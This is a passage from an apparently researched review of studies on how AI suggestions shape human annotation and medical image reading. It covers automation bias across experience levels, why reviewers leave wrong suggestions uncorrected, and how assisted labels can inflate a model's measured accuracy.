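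The researchers warn that anchoring could make reviewers complacent, so that they accept the model's output without enough scrutiny and introduce a systematic bias. They say their study was not designed to distinguish this from a real gain in consistency, and that future work should test whether people still catch the model's errors, particularly in subtle or atypical cases. Participants also felt more confident in their labels with the system (3.8 out of 5, against 3.1), which would make complacency harder to notice. The same question arises when AI help raises agreement among doctors who grade retinal images. Where a label has no single right answer, greater agreement can also hide differences of opinion that a project would want to keep.

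Levy and colleagues suggest limiting the problem by having the first annotator work without pre-filled labels and a second annotator add anything the software found that the first one missed. This loses much of the time saving but keeps the first set of labels independent of the model.

An easier check is to compare assisted annotators with unassisted ones on the same items, as in the reasoning study. If assisted annotators agree closely with each other but not with unassisted colleagues, the suggestions probably caused the agreement, although only a gold standard can show which group is right. The side-effect trial already has most of the data for this check, because eight or nine people labeled each set of notes in each condition, and nearly all the notes have gold-standard labels. Scoring the assisted labels separately where the model was wrong would give a first estimate of how much of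 the new agreement was on mistakes.

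## Medical image readers at different levels of experience

Readers, the people who mark and interpret medical images, range from students to specialists with decades of practice. In most studies, AI suggestions narrow the gap between less experienced readers and specialists. Wrong suggestions also mislead less experienced readers most. Experience protects readers somewhat, but how much depends on the kind of mistake the software makes.

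### The skill gap without AI

Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, asked 15 people to outline structures on 53 intensive-care chest X-rays without AI help. Five were medical students with some extra training, five were residents (doctors training as radiologists) with one to four years of practice, and five were radiologists with more than five years. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, agreed on the gold standard. The table gives Dice coefficients (F1 counted over pixels).

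| Structure | Students | Residents | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Left lung | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Superior vena cava | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Experience made almost no difference in outlining the heart, which has a fairly clear edge on an X-ray. It mattered most for the superior vena cava, a large vein that barely stands out from the tissue around it. Students also did badly on pneumonia. The researchers counted 16.4% of their outlines as misses because these overlapped too little with the gold standard, compared with 4.8% for senior radiologists.

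Much of the learning seems to happen early, since residents were only 0.01 behind senior radiologists on pneumonia and 0.06 behind on the vein. Years of practice explained about 14% of the variation in scores for the vein and less than 2% for every other structure. The paper is inconsistent about whether experience had a small but statistically significant effect for the lung or for the heart, but either effect is tiny. The reader with by far the most experience scored only average, and the residents' low score for the lung comes largely from one person who did not follow the instructions.

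Novices therefore have the most to gain from suggestions on structures that are hard to see. But someone who can't find a vein unaided may also struggle to notice errors in a suggested outline of it.

### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false mark on a harmless loop or branch of an artery. The radiologists did not know what the study was testing, and the researchers first showed them five scans with correct marks to build trust in the software. Both sessions mixed aided and unaided scans, so practice should not favor either way of reading.

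The table gives results without AI and then with it. Each experience level had three readers, so the first two rows are out of 30 judgments. Specificity is roughly the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the readers correctly cleared.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly absent" at false marks | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Advised follow-up at false marks | 10 → 22 | 11 → 12 | 11 → 9 |
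| Share of real aneurysms found | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| Seconds per scan | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

Without AI, the three bands judged these spots almost identically, so the false marks created the gap. Inexperienced readers became much less sure that nothing was wrong. A rating short of "certainly absent" may express only slight doubt, but these readers also advised follow-up more than twice as often, nearly always another MRI scan. The very experienced readers gave as many "certainly absent" ratings as before and advised slightly less follow-up.

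The researchers tested each band separately and found a significant change only among the inexperienced readers. A rough direct comparison of the least and most experienced bands gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference between them is probably real. But this calculation treats the 30 ratings in each band as independent, even though they came from only three people.

With AI, the gap between inexperienced and very experienced readers closed for detecting aneurysms but widened for specificity. Inexperienced readers found all the aneurysms with AI, after finding far fewer than the very experienced readers without it. Their specificity was 0.07 lower than that of the very experienced readers without AI and 0.28 lower with it, although the drop in their own specificity was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). All three experience groups read faster with AI, by 19% to 28%.

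False marks would be common in routine use. If 2% of people have an aneurysm and the software performs at the typical rates the researchers cite, about nine in ten patients it flags will not have one. Experienced readers might also be less likely to dismiss false marks in a hospital than they were in the experiment. Two radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up an AI mark they did not believe.

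### Errors that experience does not catch

Experience gave less protection against wrong suggestions in an earlier experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a suggested rating of how suspicious each mammogram looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

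A radiologist can check a mark on an artery by following the artery through neighboring images. How suspicious a mammogram looks is more a matter of degree, so even an expert may find a wrong rating reasonable.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues created plausible errors by shifting 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category, then tested six breast radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI rating first, the two least experienced followed it in 25 of 60 altered cases and the two most experienced in 18 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate at which all six followed altered ratings fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI system. But they saw the heatmaps only in their third round through the same 200 examinations, so familiarity with the images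 or the software could have contributed.

The AI's errors were much larger in the experiment in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty residents read written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The accuracy of fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

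Though still in training, these advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, probably in part because an estimate 40 points too low clashes with a description of a suspicious lump. Experience seems to protect people more when a suggestion contradicts something they can recognize than when it is only slightly off. However, the residents also did not have to interpret any images.

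Software can also miss a finding, which the aneurysm study did not test. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a study by Taib and colleagues of radiologists with significant mammogram experience. When the software missed the cancer, radiologists using it found 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% for those without it. When the software placed a false mark, specificity was higher with AI (39%) than without it (21%). The experienced radiologists could examine a false mark and judge it, but they had no mark to examine when the software missed a cancer. The test set had only 14 cases of each kind, so these percentages are imprecise.

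People who give the same wrong answer as an AI system might also have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a much larger crossover trial, in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI suggestion was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93. In 81 of those 93, the unaided diagnosis had also been wrong, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

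At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were right, and wrong suggestions overturned 12 of those right answers, or at least 31%. Those 12 are a tiny share of all the diagnoses because the AI system was rarely wrong, not because the pathologists were especially good at resisting its mistakes.

Experts can also make mistakes by distrusting good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessed Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When the AI suggestion was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct first answer to a wrong one (p = 0.042), while non-experts more often corrected a mistake.

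### How far AI narrows the gap

*AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels* (Seyed Bolouri, Dehghan and colleagues, 2025) tested two medical students, seven experienced users of lung ultrasound and five experts. The participants looked for fluid around the lung and for consolidation or collapse, where lung tissue looks solid because it holds too little air. For each of 374 clips, they rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The AI tool drew a box around the suspicious area.

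The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a random clip with the condition than to a random clip without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. With AI, all three groups reached about 0.96 for fluid and 0.94 for consolidation. The students gained 0.108 for fluid and 0.208 for consolidation, and the experienced users gained 0.05 and 0.076. Judging from the averages for all 14 readers, the experts gained only about 0.01 on each.

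Every reader worked unaided first and with AI four weeks later. By then the students had studied hundreds of clips, and beginners usually gain the most from practice, so practice could have narrowed the gap even without AI. Practice probably does not explain a gain as large as 0.208, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the AI. Only two students took part, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

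The students could have reached these scores without becoming good at ultrasound. For consolidation, the software alone had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 95%, while readers with AI averaged 89% and 90%, so a student who copied the software would have done better than the average assisted reader.

*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few of these studies to test directly whether the gap changed. Eighteen people looked for pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, on 125 chest X-rays. They ranged from radiologists to junior radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) with less than a year of experience. In the study's statistical model, senior readers' odds of a right answer were about 2.6 times those of junior readers when both worked without AI, and 1.7 times when both used it. This narrowing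 was statistically significant (p = 0.03), though the p-value may be too low because the model does not account for each person's habits across X-rays. Here too, everyone worked without AI first.

*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a crossover study, adjusted for session order, in which four junior pathologists gained about three times as much from AI as four senior ones. In a 20-reader study of aneurysm software, which *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists among Japanese approvals, the gap between junior and senior readers barely narrowed. Radiologists with less than five years of experience still scored much lower with AI than their seniors did without it.

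The table compares these results. The ultrasound and X-ray scores are AUCs, and the others use different measures of accuracy, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Task | Least experienced | Most experienced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid on lung ultrasound | 0.85 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.10 → about 0 |
| Consolidation on lung ultrasound | 0.73 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.20 → about 0 |
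| Leaked air on chest X-rays | 0.61 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.30 → 0.10 |
| Breast tissue | 0.83 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.11 → 0.04 |
| Aneurysms (radiologists only) | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

The quality of the software probably explains some of the variation. In the breast study, readers gained more on tasks where the software was more accurate. On the chest X-rays, the software alone had an AUC of 0.965, higher than any group of readers reached, even with its help.

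The effect on the gap between juniors and seniors also depends on the kind of help AI gives. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of cancer that has spread to the liver, AI helped radiologists find more tumors, but the differences between juniors and seniors remained. The juniors already found more spots than the seniors but were worse at judging what the spots were, and software that points out more spots does little to help with that.

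### AI-drawn outlines of retinal damage

Specialists often disagree when they outline damage on the retina. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior specialists marked four kinds of diabetic damage on 51 photographs of the back of the eye. On average, 38% of the lesions one specialist marked had no match from either of the others, and some of the smallest spots marked as lesions were dust on the camera lens.

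In a second phase, an AI model drew the outlines first and the readers corrected them. The overlap between readers across all lesions, measured as intersection over union, was 0.71, compared with 0.16 without AI. The paper's abstract gives the unaided overlap as 0.47, but that figure counts only lesions that at least two specialists had found, so it isn't comparable with the 0.71. On lesions that readers had in common, overlap with AI must have been close to perfect, because they reshaped only four of the outlines they kept and left the other 444 unchanged.

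Besides adding AI outlines, the second phase used only 16 of the photographs and replaced two of the senior specialists with junior ones. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues have little doubt that the outlines helped, but they say the change of readers could account for part of the improvement. Less experienced readers may be more willing to leave an outline unchanged.

About 90% of the lesions in the corrected images came from the model. Readers rejected some poor suggestions, removing 13 of the 14 outlines of cotton-wool spots, a rare type of damage that the model handled badly. But they seldom made the same corrections. Only 9 of the 37 deleted lesions were deleted by more than one reader, and no two readers added the same missing lesion. The higher agreement came almost entirely from outlines that nobody changed, so it is not evidence of higher accuracy.

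The senior specialist added 20 hemorrhages that the model had not marked, while one junior added a single hemorrhage and the other none. Experience may have protected the senior from the model's omissions, or the difference may reflect a personal habit, since the same specialist had marked about four times as many hemorrhages as the other seniors when working by hand. The study had no gold standard to establish who was right. The juniors also never worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether their skill gap with the senior narrowed.

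Readers may also stay close to an outline without knowing that software drew it. In *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting* (Hosny, Bitterman and colleagues, 2022), eight cancer doctors corrected outlines of lung tumors without being told whether a person or an AI model had drawn each one. With the AI outlines, they took 65% less time than when they started from scratch, and their results varied 32% less. The doctors may have been anchored by whatever outline they were given, or they may have agreed that it was good, but special trust in AI can't explain these results.

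## Why reviewers leave wrong suggestions uncorrected

Reviewers leave some wrong suggestions in place even when the right answer is on the screen. To find out why, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants accepted more errors when correcting them took extra work, and those who viewed AI favorably accepted more than skeptics did. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor the quality of the first few suggestions made a clear difference.

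### Ideas from survey research

The hypotheses about why reviewers leave wrong suggestions uncorrected come from survey research, where staff sort written answers into categories and a second person checks their choices. In 2012, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues described four habits that lead checkers to miss mistakes. Checkers save mental effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, and trust sources they like. They also expect a source to follow some logic, so a random error can look deliberate.

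Beck and colleagues registered predictions based on the first three habits before collecting data. They did not test the fourth because they could neither control nor observe what annotators expected of the system. They also predicted that a bonus would discourage shortcuts, although earlier studies of bonuses had mixed results.

The prediction about effort had the most support from earlier surveys. If answering "yes" to a question brings up several more questions, some respondents learn to answer "no". An annotator who has to do extra work after marking a suggestion wrong has the same reason to mark it right.

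### Scripted suggestions and eight conditions

Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement giving an AI-suggested figure, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. One statement was "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The figure of 533 was correct, but the table also gave 869 for 2019, so a suggestion of 869 would have been a wrong-year error.

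The researchers wrote every suggestion themselves instead of running an AI system, a method known as Wizard of Oz. They based the errors on ones that language models had made in an earlier project. This let them give everyone the same errors on the same tables and decide which suggestions came first. With a real model, they could not have chosen where the errors fell, which would probably have been on the hardest tables.

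The experiment varied three factors. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while others could move on without doing so. Half the participants also learned, just before starting, that the most accurate 10% would earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of the eight combinations of these factors.

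Everyone saw the same last seven suggestions, three right and four wrong, and only these counted towards the four outcomes. Accuracy is the share of the seven that the participant judged correctly, and the correction rate is the share they rejected, rightly or wrongly. Undercorrection is the share of the four wrong suggestions that they accepted, and overcorrection is the share of the three right ones that they rejected. A participant who rejected three of the wrong suggestions and one of the right ones would have an accuracy of 5/7, a correction rate of 4/7, an undercorrection of 1/4 and an overcorrection of 1/3.

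A week before the annotation task, 3,187 people answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers presented the survey as unrelated to the task so that it would not influence how people annotated. Only 1,230 of those surveyed came back for the task. The task's other 1,554 participants did not take the survey, so their attitudes are unknown.

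### The size of each effect

The odds ratios below come from the full regression results in Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), which reports an earlier version of the analysis. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For the three experimental factors, each odds ratio is an average over the four combinations of the other two factors.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Correction rate | Wrong suggestions left | Right suggestions changed |
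|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a correction required | 1.03 | 0.79 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| First three suggestions wrong | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Bonus offered | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Favorable attitude to AI | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.38 | 0.89 |

The last row compares people at or above the median attitude score with people below it.

### Extra work for a correction

Participants who had to type the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Their odds of leaving a wrong suggestion uncorrected were 24% higher, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 13% to 36%. Someone who would otherwise leave 30% of wrong suggestions uncorrected would leave about 35%. Beck lists a smaller, non-significant effect of 11%, but that figure applies only to participants who had no bonus and saw three right suggestions at the start.

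Accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement (68%) than without it (66%, p = 0.028), because participants also changed fewer right suggestions. The regression shows almost no difference in accuracy, perhaps because it compares people who took similar amounts of time, and the requirement itself added time. Beck and colleagues describe the result as lower engagement, but the result was a drop in the number of corrections.

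*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offers a mathematical model of this behavior. A person can accept the AI system's answer, which is right with probability $P_{AI}$, or work out their own, which is right with probability $P_H$ but costs effort $\lambda$. If a right answer earns $\gamma$ and a wrong one loses $\beta$, accepting pays whenever

$$P_H - P_{AI} \le \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose the effort of working out an answer is worth 1 penny to a reviewer, and a right answer is worth 10 pennies more than a wrong one. It then makes sense for the reviewer to accept the AI system's answer unless their own would be at least 10 percentage points more reliable. Reviewers can therefore knowingly defer to a system that is less accurate than they are.

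The same reasoning explains why having to type corrections reduced both kinds of rejection. If rejecting a suggestion takes no extra work, an annotator should reject any suggestion that is more likely wrong than right. If avoiding the typing matters a fifth as much to them as getting the answer right, they should reject a suggestion only when they are at least 60% sure it is wrong. They need more evidence before rejecting a suggestion, even though they are no worse at spotting errors.

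Saving effort may not be the whole explanation. Participants had to find a better figure in the table before they could type a correction, and some may have discovered while looking that the suggestion was correct. That could explain why they changed fewer correct suggestions, but not why they left more wrong ones in place.

### First impressions and the bonus

Starting with three wrong suggestions had no measurable effect on the odds that reviewers left later errors uncorrected. The approximate confidence interval runs from 9% lower to 10% higher, so even a moderate effect is unlikely in this setting. The result was the same when the researchers excluded people who had given the same answer to all ten tables.

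Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either checked each figure afresh or already had firm beliefs about AI. The design also gave first impressions little time to affect later judgments. People who started with three correct suggestions soon saw four wrong ones, and the tutorial had already shown everyone one correct and one wrong example. Three correct suggestions may be too few to build trust, since the experiments on brain scans and mammograms used five or ten. A more realistic test would use a model that works well for weeks before it fails.

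The bonus was small. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. In the model above, a reward that size would hardly change whether a participant checks a figure, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a much larger bonus. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already trying hard and that the task limited their accuracy.

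In the dissertation, participants who had both the bonus and the typing requirement rejected fewer suggestions than the separate effects of the two would predict. But the analysis includes 16 such combined effects across the four outcomes, so one or two could easily be significant by chance.

### Attitudes to AI

People who viewed AI favorably had 38% higher odds of leaving a wrong suggestion in place. They also changed slightly fewer correct suggestions, but their overall accuracy was lower. Beck and colleagues call attitudes toward AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics.

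The dissertation's figures only partly support this. Attitudes made more difference than sex or age to the odds of leaving errors, but some differences between ethnic groups were larger. Black participants, for example, had about twice the odds of Asian participants, and the study was not designed to explain why. Speed also made more difference than attitudes. The other three quarters of participants had a little over half the odds of leaving an error that the fastest quarter had. The later analysis splits attitudes into four groups instead of two, which could make the effect of attitudes look larger.

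The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so skepticism may not be what made people accurate. Skeptics might be more careful or better at reading tables. Participants who had not taken the survey presumably held a mix of views, yet they were about as accurate as the AI-friendly group. People who return for a second task a week later may therefore differ in other ways that affect accuracy, such as conscientiousness.

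Skepticism also helps most when suggestions are often wrong, and four of the seven in this experiment were. Suppose skeptics leave 30% of wrong suggestions uncorrected and change 35% of right ones, which is close to the averages. The odds ratios then imply that people who favor AI leave 37% of wrong suggestions uncorrected and change 32% of right ones.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Skeptics' accuracy | AI-friendly reviewers' accuracy |
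|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7 | 68% | 65% |
| 1 in 20 | 65% | 67% |

Skeptics catch more errors in both cases, but when errors are rare they lose more by rejecting right suggestions. This assumes that people behave the same way however often the suggestions are wrong. They may not, since someone who rarely sees an error has less reason to keep looking for one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on labeling where the targets, such as fraud or product defects, are rare. Such experiments are a better guide to reviewing a good model's suggestions than a test in which most suggestions are wrong.

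### Errors that people could not recognize

How often participants caught an error depended far more on the type of error than on any of the experimental conditions. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught 31% of figures that were wrong only under the annotation rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen and required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be in tonnes.

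If the four error types were equally common among the wrong suggestions, rule-based errors would make up about half of those that reviewers left uncorrected. The typing requirement raised the share left uncorrected by only about 5 percentage points. Better instructions or trained reviewers would probably help more with rule-based errors than an easier way to correct them.

Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct figure. Only 21% accepted the suggestion for the BlackBerry table. To recognize that it was correct, they needed to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, using either the average for the local grid or the specific electricity they have contracted to buy. This suggestion was apparently one of the three correct ones that counted, so it alone would have produced most of the overcorrection. It may also explain why the typing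 requirement did not lower accuracy, because participants who accepted the BlackBerry figure to avoid work got it right.

The participants were crowd workers in the United States, who typically had experience of hundreds of online tasks but no training in emissions accounting. Specialists might catch more of the rule-based errors, though they might still be reluctant to do extra work. The ten tables took about nine minutes, with people spending 71 seconds on each of the first three and 48 on each of the rest. Over a full day, the effort of typing corrections might matter more.

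### Whether the suggestions caused the mistakes

The experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show how many of the accepted errors were over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?*, the study of tutoring decisions, included such a group and found that on questions where the AI suggestion was wrong, participants who saw it were wrong significantly more often than those who saw no suggestion. Among participants who saw only the AI system's label, experienced tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and people recruited online on 75.5%. The suggestions therefore caused some of the mistakes in that study, and experience gave only modest protection, as it did for some medical readers.

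Beck and colleagues also told every participant that the suggestions came from an AI system, so they could not test whether people treat suggestions from a person differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by asking teachers to review student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they attributed either to an AI system or to another teacher. The sample was more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

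Teachers who revised overly harsh scores left 22% more unfairness in place when the scores were labeled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. The label made no significant difference for scores that were too lenient. So merely believing that a machine produced an answer can make experts less willing to change it, at least when a score is too harsh.

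Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that these teachers said they distrusted AI. This does not contradict the finding that skeptics catch more errors, because a skeptical teacher may still have corrected more than a trusting one. But a project should not assume that reviewers who say they distrust AI will correct its mistakes.

### Equal effort for accepting and correcting

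It seems sensible to design annotation tools so that accepting a suggestion takes as much effort as correcting it. This is an inference, because the experiment varied only the effort of correcting a suggestion and never added work to accepting one.

One way to equalize the effort is to have annotators click on the right figure in the table, whether or not it matches the suggestion, so that they would have to find the figure before accepting the suggestion. This would use up some of the time that suggestions save, and it would not help annotators who misunderstand the rules.

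Beck and colleagues recommend dividing the work, with one group judging whether suggestions are right and another correcting those the first group rejects. The first group would probably reject more suggestions that were right, as participants did when they didn't have to type a correction. The second group could restore those, but nobody would recheck the wrong suggestions that the first group accepted.

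## Labels on which reasonable people differ

Beck and colleagues could count their participants' mistakes because each emissions figure the participants checked was either right or wrong. Many labels can't be scored this way. If 100 people read a sarcastic comment about immigrants and 60 call it offensive, the other 40 have not necessarily made a mistake. Someone who wants to know how readers will take the comment needs the 60–40 split, which a majority label of "offensive" omits.

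*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation project. Descriptive projects ask annotators for their own views, as an opinion survey does, while prescriptive projects ask everyone to apply the single view set out in the guidelines. In a descriptive project, good labels reproduce the range of answers people would give on their own. AI suggestions that turned a 60–40 split into 95–5 would make those labels worse, even though measured agreement would rise. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) therefore chooses annotators to cover a range of viewpoints and estimates a separate answer for each perspective.

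### Themes in community conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment on how suggestions affect labels of this kind. Their 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from recorded conversations. In the main dataset, New Yorkers talked about the COVID-19 pandemic and their vaccination decisions. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as "getting back to normal" and "mistrust or skepticism", and annotators ticked every theme they found in a quote. A partial replication used conversations held in Boston before a mayoral election.

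In each condition, five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and nobody worked in more than one condition. The control group saw only the quote. A second group also saw a line of text with "Suggested tags" from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A third group saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options. A fifth group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

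The researchers predicted that suggestions would save time, but assisted annotators took longer. In New York, unaided annotators took 54.3 seconds per quote, while the assisted groups took 66.2 seconds with highlighted labels, about 78 with either form of GPT-4 text, and 91.1 with Llama's text. In Boston, suggestions raised the time from 72.2 to 84.4 seconds. Assisted annotators also had to rate the suggestions for each quote, which may explain much of the difference. But to explain all of it in New York, that one short rating would have to take 12 to 37 seconds, depending on the group, so reading and weighing the suggestions probably took time too.

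Assisted annotators in New York felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community better. But there was no significant difference between conditions on test questions, where about 12% of answers were wrong. These questions were easy, using quotes that nearly everyone in a pilot had labeled the same way, so they could only show whether people had grasped the basic task.

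Annotators took most of the suggestions. A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when the suggestions were on screen. All five chose 8% of the labels when unaided and 38% when the interface highlighted them. Since all five had seen the same suggestions, they gave the project fewer than five independent judgments, a problem that *JABER* (2026) describes for annotation in general.

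The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, making it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. With text suggestions, a majority found it in 19, tied with "getting back to normal" as the second most common. A health department reading the assisted labels would conclude that research evidence mattered far more to residents than one reading the unaided labels would.

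The unaided labels were not necessarily better. Someone ticking themes on a list of 20 can easily overlook one that a suggestion would have included. The experiment had no expert labels for comparison, so it shows that suggestions changed the answers but not whether they improved them.

### How a model's score can rise without the model changing

Suppose a project has GPT-4 label quotes, asks annotators to review the labels, and uses the majority's answers as the gold standard for scoring GPT-4's original labels. Every suggestion that annotators accepted only because they had seen it counts as a correct answer, so the score partly measures how persuasive the suggestions were.

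For "basing decisions on data", GPT-4's F1 was 0.36 against labels that people made unaided and 0.81 against labels made with its suggestions. The counts below reproduce those scores. The 4 and the 19 come from the paper, and the other counts are reconstructed.

| Gold standard | Quotes with the theme in the gold standard | Quotes with the theme according to GPT-4 | In both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
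| Unaided annotators | 4 | 18 | 4 | 8/22 = 0.36 |
| Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions | 19 | 18 | 15 | 30/37 = 0.81 |

GPT-4's labels are the same in both rows. Its average F1 across all 20 themes rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and the largest increase was from 0.20 to 0.76, for health education by community organizations. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against labels that people made with Llama's suggestions.

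The score of 0.47 may understate how good GPT-4 was, because crowd workers are an unreliable standard for a task this hard. But the assisted score would have been high whether GPT-4 was good or not, so it can't show how good GPT-4 was.

Circular scoring also hides differences between models. Suppose annotators copy the suggestion on a share $c$ of items and otherwise label as they would have done alone. A model that matches unaided labels on a share $m$ of items will then appear to match on

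$$c + (1 - c)\,m$$

If $c$ is 0.6, a model that matches unaided people 50% of the time scores 0.80 and one that matches them 30% of the time scores 0.72, so a 20-point gap between the models shrinks to 8 points.

The same thing can happen in tasks with much stricter rules. In grammatical annotation, people often correct the output of a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) found in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* that this practice made parsers look more accurate than they were and produced lower-quality annotations than people made without the parser.

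A less obvious version arises when the gold standard comes from the same source as the model's training labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a classifier trained on a public dataset. Measured against that dataset's labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

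Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images, where the classifier steered students towards the dataset's label. The panel's grades are not fully reliable either, since its members agreed little better than chance on the full scale before they discussed the images. Still, a researcher who used only the dataset's labels would have reported a clear benefit, even though that benefit depends heavily on how the indeterminate images are scored.

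### Explanations that change people's minds

Unlike Schroeder and colleagues, who showed annotators only labels, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested labels with explanations. Each of 124 American crowd workers read short extracts from three news articles on the same story, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, without seeing the outlets' names. For each article, they judged whether it leaned left, center or right and rated their confidence, then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o and answered again. The explanation was one sentence for half the participants and three points for the rest.

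Participants changed 51 of their 372 answers, 42 of them to the AI label. Their agreement with the AI rose from 61% to 72%, and alpha among participants rose from 0.18 to 0.28. People changed 19.9% of their answers after a detailed explanation and 7.5% after a brief one. GPT-4o gave different labels in the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles, but the difference in how often people changed their answers remained when the researchers left those articles out.

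The only outside benchmark was each outlet's usual political leaning, which is more a convention than a truth about each article. The AI labels matched it 49% of the time. Participants moved towards the AI labels whether or not those labels matched, so their own labels became more alike. When the AI label matched the outlet's leaning, participants' match rate rose from 68% to 76%, and when it didn't, their rate fell from 26% to 18%. Their overall match rate stayed at 47%, but their confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases.

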